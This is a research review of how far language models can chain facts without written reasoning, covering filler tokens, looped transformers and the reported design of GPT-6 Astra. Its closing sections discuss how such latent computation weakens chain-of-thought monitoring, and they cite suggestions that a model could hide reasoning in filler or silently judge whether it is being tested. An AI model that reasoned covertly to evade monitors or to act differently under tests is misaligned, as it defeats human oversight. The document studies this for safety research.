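Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested a wide range of models for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). The questions use numbers to link otherwise unrelated facts. Each starts with a fact that is a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The model must then use that number to find another fact, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number, or which US state joined the union in that position. A third hop might ask for the state's flower or the prize winner's year of birth.

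One question asks for the flower of the state whose number in order of admission to the Union matches Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model has to recall 37, then Nebraska, then the flower. Hardly any text would mention Pushkin together with Nebraska's flower, so the model is unlikely to have memorized a link between them. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and left out steps that a familiar phrase nearly answers, such as "the 17th US president", which is almost another name for Andrew Johnson.

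Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the facts are ones that a leading model knows. Immediate answers were much less reliable:

| Correct without chain of thought | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
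| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a sequence of numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. GPT-4's scores are its best with filler, with the question repeated, or with neither.

If Gemini 3 Pro knows the single facts as well as Opus 4.5 does, its compositionality gap with filler is about 40%. GPT-3's gap was about the same, but most of the questions in its test had possible shortcuts, while the questions Gemini 3 Pro answered have few or none.

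No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell more sharply than its results on shorter questions would suggest. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, the model would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to its actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. This calculation is rough because questions of different lengths use different facts, but it suggests that the model reaches a limit on the number of hops it can handle, rather than losing the same share of answers at every hop.

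Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be too high, because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, showed it 20 solved examples, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The scores would still be too high if the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10%. The model's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, because those questions are easy for a model that can write out the steps.

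### Adding two facts and chaining them

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao turned this prediction into two questions on a prediction market, each about whether a model could solve a particular problem by 2026. The easier problem is to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

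Both questions require recalling two numbers and adding them. The harder one then requires another lookup that depends on the sum. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong every time. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed in both respects.

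A larger set of similar questions showed the same pattern. When the models only had to add two recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% with the question repeated five times. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. As with comparison questions, a network can recall the two numbers in parallel, but naming the element adds a step that must come after the addition.

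Models also did better at adding several recalled numbers than at following the same number of hops, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. When adding six numbers, with totals typically close to 300, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right answer 75% of the time. An approximate sum is of little use if the next step is to look up an element by its atomic number, because even the next number belongs to a different element.

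### What filler and repetition add

Filler did not help earlier models. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 performed the same with filler as without it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to gain measurably. On a set of mostly easy competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained filler, and by the same amount when the prompt stated the problem five times.

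A filler token contains no information about the question, but the network still runs all its layers at that position and can attend to the question from there. In a standard transformer, filler therefore allows more computation in parallel but doesn't add layers in sequence. Unlike a written intermediate step, it cannot carry a result from a high layer back to the first layer.

Explanations of how filler raises scores on sequential questions are partly inference. The network may be able to run several retrievals in parallel, or hold the bridge entity at one position while another position looks up the next fact. Either would help if the network has enough layers for both hops but often fails to use them well. Repeating the question could also help in another way, because words in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the word "spouse"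 comes before the song and cannot attend to it unless the question is repeated. Outside researchers cannot test these explanations on Gemini 3 Pro because they cannot inspect its hidden states.

Researchers can inspect the internal states of open models, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did so with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 in *Reading Between the Dots*. One two-hop task asks for the last letter of an unstated name, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Adding filler tokens raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues then combined logit lens readings from all the filler tokens in questions the models answered correctly. The unstated name was among the two strongest candidate words in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi, so the models often represented the bridge entity at tokens that had no connection with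 it.

In another task, the models added two recalled numbers. When they answered correctly, the first number was readable early in the filler, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When they answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, which suggests that the models had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what it represents in the filler. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored attention data for the filler tokens from the first question into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second, and became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. The filler therefore affects the answer, though the model evidently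 arrives at its answer in other ways too.

The most relevant evidence on sequential computation comes from small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as without filler, but at more positions. This fits the view that filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more sequential steps. However, the comparison was visual and covered only one task, and the prompt supplied the numbers, so the model didn't have to recall them.

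A reader of Greenblatt's mathematics study suggested a simpler explanation, that filler makes the prompt look like one in which a correct answer matters. Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the sentence explaining the filler, and 51.1% when the prompt called the filler numbers distractors. Brauer and colleagues found no gain when the filler came before the question, which also suggests that the model has to process the question at the filler tokens.

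Some filler does change a model's accuracy, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B could multiply four-digit numbers about 90% of the time without written steps. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised this by 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem, but fell to 32% with filler.

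### Known facts in memory and in the prompt

Greenblatt's test mostly covers closed models and counts every question, whether or not the model knows each fact. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the year the director of *Jaws* was born, and kept a chain only if the model could answer every single-hop question in it.

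The model had to complete each chain from memory, with the facts given in the prompt under invented names, and with the facts given in the prompt under the real names. Both prompt versions also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model could not find the answer just by looking for a year.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in memory only | 37–64% | – | 12% or less | 2–6% |
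| Facts in the prompt, invented names | 100% | 94% or more | 81% (Kimi) | 4–29% |
| Facts in the prompt, real names | – | – | – | 36–71% |

The memory scores at two hops correspond to a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. All three models combined the same kinds of facts perfectly when both were in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving and using stored facts, as it was for Llama with Russ and Hay. Greenblatt's results are consistent with this. Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions when the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and several copies of the question.

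Even with the facts in the prompt, the network has to follow the chain one link at a time. Kimi's accuracy with invented names fell from 99% at three hops to 58% at five and 29% at six. Picking one of the 17 chains at random would give about 6% accuracy, so the lowest score at six hops is no better than guessing. Accuracy at six hops was considerably higher with real names. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the model using both its memory and the prompt, though familiar names may also be easier to keep apart than invented ones.

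They also tested 15 open models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on a harder question. The prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name any point exactly two links from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40%. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about 15% of the time.

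This result is compatible with the perfect scores on two-hop Wikidata chains because the tasks differ. A relation such as "director" leads to a single entity, whereas each point in the random network has three neighbours on average, so the model has to explore several branches and reject any point that is also a direct neighbour. The other 12 models showed the same sharp drop between one link and two.

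### Why tests disagree

Scores for two stored facts range from about 6% to more than 80%, depending on the test and the model:

| Test | Two-hop accuracy | Which questions count | Protection against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 83–85% through a country, 6–7% through a year | Those whose facts the model knows | No shared document found for the first and last entities; likely guesses excluded |
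| Greenblatt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 31% and 60% | All | Numbers join unrelated facts |
| Detkov and colleagues, three open models | 37–64% | Those whose facts the model knows | No direct Wikidata link between the first and last entities |

Differences between the filters explain some of the variation. Wikidata has no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, but many articles about Spielberg mention both. The SOCRATES filter would remove this pair, but the filter used by Detkov and colleagues would keep it. Some of the correct answers they counted as recall from memory may therefore come from shortcuts. If so, the real gap between combining facts from memory and combining facts given in the prompt is even larger than they measured.

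The familiarity of the facts also seems to matter, but its effect is hard to isolate. When Greenblatt made an easier set of questions from facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. But every question in that set asked for a US state or a chemical element, so the type of answer had also changed and there were fewer possible answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53% on the same set. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the set left out.

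The type of bridge entity also appears to matter less in newer models. In SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 almost always failed when the bridge was a year. Many of Greenblatt's questions also use a year to find a prize winner. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, close to the SOCRATES result, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. The two sets of questions involve different people and wording, so measuring the improvement properly would require running SOCRATES on recent models.

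### Larger models or newer training

Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of size from those of training. Anthropic's product line allows a rough comparison, because each generation came in tiers: Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is the largest. Greenblatt tested several of them on arithmetic expressions with six to eight numbers, which they had to evaluate without written steps:

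| Correct answers | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |

When the problem was stated once, moving from Sonnet to Opus within a generation added 10 to 16 points, and moving from version 4 to version 4.5 within a tier added 3 to 9. The larger tiers also gained more from having the problem repeated, while Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing. If the tiers reflect parameter count, size contributed more than one generation of training did. Progress between generations of OpenAI's models was uneven. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 all scored 15% to 16% on these problems, and GPT-5.2 scored 25%.

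Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 on both sets of mathematics problems but did worse on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. Evidently, training that improves calculation within a forward pass can fail to improve a model's ability to combine stored facts, or even make it worse.

Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 offer the best comparison for the effect of training alone, because K2.5 is a later version of the same size that also learned to reason in writing. With that reasoning switched off and no filler, K2.5 scored 39% on adding two recalled numbers, compared with 27% for K2, and 31% on systems of equations, compared with 18%. Brauer and colleagues designed these tests to study filler and did not run them on both models under identical conditions. The differences are still large enough to suggest that training can improve latent computation without adding parameters, although neither task involves a chain of stored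 facts.

A very large model does not necessarily benefit from filler either. Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters improved slightly on the letter questions, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition. Models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than 3,000 also failed the random-network questions. Greater size evidently did not remove the difficulty, but the models also differed in training and design, so the result does not rule out a benefit from size.

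Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a limit of about two or three hops in an informal test with 24 multi-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro had roughly the same limit on Greenblatt's questions, though the two tests are too different for a precise comparison.

### How much thinking fits into an immediate answer

Hops are one way to measure what a model can do without writing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in June 2026, used the time a person needs for the same task. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from reasoning in writing. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the probability of success to the human solving time $t$:

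$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log t)}}$$

Since longer tasks are harder, $b$ is negative. The model's time horizon, $e^{-a/b}$, is the value of $t$ at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one minute to about an hour. The horizon has doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

Some of the solving times come from people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question in writing. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days, so the upward trend does not depend on the human times.

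The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, hidden messages and reasoning about deception. A model can improve on many of these by recognising patterns, calculating faster or knowing more, without getting better at chaining facts. The same model can be much better at mathematics than at chaining facts. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the competition problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes, when the prompt repeated the problems. But it failed in all 128 attempts to name the element in Gao's harder question, which someone who knew the facts could do in seconds.

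Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans. They regard their figures as a lower bound because a model could hide reasoning in text that looks harmless, such as filler. When Kimi K2.5 was asked to write its own filler, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 29% to 46%. If the horizon keeps doubling every year, it will reach about 25 minutes by 2030, but rough estimates suggest that GPT-6 Astra may already be in that range.

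## Networks that run the same layers more than once

An ordinary transformer has to identify John Lennon before it reaches the layer that stores the fact about his spouse. A looped transformer can still retrieve that fact if it identifies him later, because it sends its hidden states back through the same layers before it produces a token. The idea, also known as recurrent depth, dates from 2018. It drew much more attention in September 2026, when a news report linked it to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can follow longer chains of facts than its predecessor without writing out the steps.

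### One copy of each fact

In the earlier hypothetical network, layer 20 stores the performer of "Imagine" and layer 10 stores the spouse of John Lennon. On the first loop, layer 20 retrieves Lennon after layer 10 has already run. A looped network then feeds the state back through its layers, so layer 10 receives a representation of Lennon on the second loop and can retrieve Yoko Ono. One copy of each fact is enough, regardless of which is in the higher layer. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used to repair failures, does something similar, except that the experimenter moves the state back to an earlier layer.

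Longer chains may need more loops. If each fact sits in a different, randomly chosen layer, the network needs an extra loop every time a fact is in a lower layer than the one before it. The chance that a given number of loops is enough is then:

| | One loop | Two loops | Three loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three facts | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Four facts | 4% | 50% | 96% |

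These are upper limits, because they assume that the lower layers can use whatever the upper layers hand back to them.

Running the same layers more than once saves storage but not computation. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does about as much work per token as a network with 44 different layers but stores only half as many layer weights. Its developers found that a third loop helped too little to justify the extra computation. Raschka also describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its accuracy on multi-step mathematics problems. These results are consistent with the idea that loops let a network make better use of the facts it has.

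### Back attention

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) proposed a smaller change in *Back Attention*, after studying how Llama 2 7B handles prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. They compared how the model ranked three candidates in 568 questions of this kind, where all three entities were people. The model ranked the right answer highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity highest in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, the top candidate was the answer to a question that skips the first relation, which here would be Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

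To find out why the bridge so often wins, they scored each neuron in the upper layers by how much it raises the log probability of an answer $s$:

$$\log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

where $v$ is the neuron's contribution and $h$ is the hidden state it adds to. When the model wrongly preferred the bridge, the word "mother" had a much stronger influence on the result than when it was right.

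The model needs to know who the mother is, but the upper layers at "mother" also favour "Maria" as an output. Later words cannot affect the state at that position, so it is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where "Maria" is the correct continuation. In the failures, the model drew on this information at around layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 to find Maria's spouse. Those layers made "Leopold" more probable, but they made "Maria" more probable still. Models may so often give the bridge entity instead of the answer because the bridge entity arrives late and also competes with the answer.

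With back attention, the lower layers at "spouse" can use what the upper layers computed at "mother", with most of the network's layers still to run. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained with back attention matched an ordinary two-layer one. Adding back attention to four pretrained language models raised their accuracy on five reasoning datasets.

A model does not always need both hops to reach the right answer. In the Mozart example, the answer is Leopold, who was Mozart's father as well as his mother's spouse, and Yu and colleagues found that the lower layers already retrieve both parents' names at "Mozart".

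### Why a second loop is not enough

Sharing layers fixed most of the failures in the small networks of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, but the people in their test questions had usually served as bridges in training examples. Tianyi Zhang and Feiying Chen removed that help in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They used the two separate groups of 500 entities from *DiscoLoop*, with ten facts about each entity. The training text contained all 10,000 single facts, but its 10,000 two-hop sentences came only from the first group, so no entity in the second group served as a bridge during training.

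They tested three existing designs: a transformer that runs four layers twice, an ordinary eight-layer transformer, and DiscoLoop. Between loops, DiscoLoop converts the network's prediction at each position back into an input vector and adds it to the hidden state there. None of the three ever answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second group correctly, whether they were trained to predict every token or only the answers.

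The plain looped network may have needed more two-hop examples. It was trained on two for each single fact in the first group, and doubling that number did not help. But earlier looped networks had learned to answer such questions with about 7 or 13 per fact.

Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped networks called Baton, which hands the bridge entity to the second loop in the form it would have as a word in the text. Suppose the question is "Imagine's performer's spouse is". During the first loop, the network predicts how "Imagine's performer is" would continue. It then averages the input embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

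$$\phi(h) = \sum_{v} q(v \mid h)\, W_v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the hidden state that makes the prediction, $q(v \mid h)$ is the probability it gives to token $v$, and $W_v$ is that token's input embedding. If the network is confident that the performer is Lennon, the result is almost exactly the embedding of his name. The network places this result in an extra slot, which the answer position can read during the second loop. The second hop then looks much like the single-fact prompt "Lennon's spouse is". This process is close to writing the bridge down, but the word never appears in the output.

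The three versions differ mainly in where the prediction comes from. Baton-H takes it from the ordinary hidden states. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ compute it in a separate set of states that have no training targets of their own. Their average accuracy on questions about the second group was:

| | Trained on answers only, peak | Same, end of training | Trained on every token, peak | Same, end of training |
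|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 96% or more | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Language models learn to predict every token, so the right-hand columns are the more realistic test. Baton-H fails there because, in "Imagine's performer's spouse is", it needs the hidden state at the end of "Imagine's performer's" to predict "Lennon", while training pushes that state to predict the next word, "spouse". When Zhang and Chen removed this one training target, peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, but accuracy had fallen to 6% by the end of training.

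Baton-Q has a different weakness. When it reads a single fact, the answer position can copy an answer that the network computed in the first loop. The second loop can then get single facts right without looking anything up, so these facts stop training the lookup that two-hop questions need. Hiding the copied answer raised Baton-Q's final accuracy from 29% to 80% when it was trained on answers only. DiscoLoop allows the same kind of copying, and Zhang and Chen think this is why it failed in their tests.

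The form of the bridge matters too. When Baton-Q₀ was changed to pass on the hidden state instead of the embedding, its peak accuracy fell from 100% to 2%, even though the first loop still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. As in Shi's experiments on pretrained models, the second lookup needed the entity in a form it could use. Shi got poor results from forcing a state high in the network to resemble the input embedding, but Baton feeds the embedding in at the bottom, where the lower layers can process it as usual.

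The decline of Baton-Q₀ is harder to explain. Late in training, it still answered every single-fact question about the second group correctly. In nearly all runs, its first loop also identified the bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge raised two-hop accuracy by at most 18 points. The network had therefore lost much of its ability to do the second lookup for these entities, even though it could still recall the same facts when asked about them on their own.

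Zhang and Chen suspected that the network was memorizing chance patterns in the training text. For example, ten relations could follow "Imagine's performer's", but the training set contains only some of them, and a network can lower its loss by learning which. When they replaced the single next-word target in such places with the exact frequencies of the next words in the training set, final accuracy rose from 49% to 73%. When they instead gave every possible next word its expected probability, whether or not it appeared there in the training set, accuracy was 58%. Accuracy stayed at 99% or higher only when they also removed every target in the two-hop sentences except the answer. Zhang and Chen do not know how the other targets damage the second lookup.

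These networks are tiny and process only one kind of sentence, so the results are weak evidence about commercial models. But they show that a loop only makes a second lookup possible. The network still has to learn to do it, and training to predict ordinary text can make that harder to learn.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's design

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article described a looped transformer similar to one by Geiping and colleagues (2025) and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable. The Geiping model has two layers at the bottom, two at the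 top, and four in between that can run up to 64 times.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused. He said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons that do not depend on architectural changes. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that Pachocki promised more details later.

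Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor rules out looping. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit it, but still considers some form of looping highly likely. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that one run through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Ryan Greenblatt raised the possibility that OpenAI keeps the number of loops low for now but could easily increase it. It is unclear how well that would work. Geiping and colleagues' model worked with more loops than it normally used in training, but other looped models have become unreliable when given more.

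### What a limit on depth rules out

Opaque serial depth, a measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives claims like Pachocki's a more exact meaning. It counts the elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, in the longest chain that a person cannot read. In a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the first hidden layer adds 2 steps, a multiplication and a simple function. The second adds 4, because it also sums four numbers in pairs. The output adds 3, for a total of 9. Rearranging the same calculation might shorten the chain, so the method gives only an upper bound.

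For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Even at the maximum length, the second term adds only 340 steps. Running all the layers twice would roughly double the total, just as doubling the number of layers would. By this measure, a 32-layer network that loops twice is no more opaque than an ordinary one with 64 layers.

The measure does separate ordinary looping from designs that carry hidden results from one token to the next. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state along the text, depth grows as

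$$O\big((L + T)\log D\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the length of the hidden state. Depth then increases in proportion to the length of the text. A looped transformer could have a similar property if it saves memory by letting early loops at one token read what later loops stored at the tokens before it. Geiping and colleagues describe such a scheme. Each token would get a fixed number of loops, but the hidden calculation could keep getting longer as the model writes. Pachocki's short statement does not specify whether the limit applies to one token or to a whole answer.

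It is also uncertain how low a limit on depth has to be. Fabien Roger proposes treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 operations. Geoffrey Irving objects that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. Evidence on time horizons gives some support to his concern. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the length of task a model can do without chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase task length about sixfold. The estimate comes from open models that also differ in other ways, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Even so, an increase in depth "within a factor of two" may have a large effect.

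### How many steps Astra can take without writing

Subramani wrote 24 prompts to test this and ran them on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model. Subramani told the models to answer immediately without working anything out, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

One question asks for a chemical element. Its atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, and an international airport bears that inventor's name. The shortest version says that the airport serves Belgrade. Longer versions describe Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, then describe the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and finally describe Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born:

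| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% suggests that the number of steps was the problem. The scores for the Danube and Ulm are too close to tell apart with 50 answers each. The lowest scores are hard to interpret because most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed among the matching elements would be right about one time in six.

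Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might also find the right one without working out which city the question means. But if Astra had relied on that shortcut, the length of the description should have made little difference.

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. One question was about a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol never did. Neither could decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly obscure, Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. However, 20 attempts at one question show how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would do on similar ones.

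Broader tests also show an improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics without chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

Rough estimates from the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues used support the same conclusion, but some of these benchmarks are now too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the fitted curve, which gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, is a poor guide to its limit. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra fails them all, lowers the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Most of that precision comes from the assumption. The horizon also varies widely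 between tasks, from under a minute on some number puzzles to more than an hour on detecting sabotage from another model's actions.

### Does looping explain the jump?

Subramani thinks looping may explain much of Astra's improvement. A looped network can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and the hidden state it sends back holds far more information than the single token a model adds to its chain of thought at each step. This would explain why Astra improved so much at chains of facts, where the order of retrieval matters, without a large increase in total depth. In an informal test with randomly generated chains of arithmetic, Astra managed roughly three times as many steps as any other OpenAI model tested. Subramani finds it unsatisfying to attribute such results to greater intelligence, because some mechanism must still perform the extra steps.

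Raschka expects better training methods and data to account for most of Astra's success, with looping helping a little. Raschka cites a comparison of models with about the same size and compute per token, in which looped transformers needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, a useful but modest saving. More capable models also tend to write less for the same result. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and few people would attribute that difference to looping.

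Neither argument is conclusive. A small gain in average loss could hide a large gain on multi-hop questions, which make up very little of ordinary text. On the other hand, training alone can improve latent computation, as the comparison between Kimi K2 and K2.5 suggested, and the Baton experiments show that looped networks need the right training to benefit. Only OpenAI can run a direct test, which would be to run Astra with fewer loops, if it has any, and see which questions it can no longer answer.

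The answer matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's written reasoning. If loops are the main cause, developers could protect that reasoning by agreeing to limit them. If better training is the main cause, limiting depth will not be enough, because models of the same depth will keep learning to do more without writing. OpenAI reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could, and that this leaves monitors with only the model's actions to examine. Pachocki, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, describes the ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning as "progressively diminishing".
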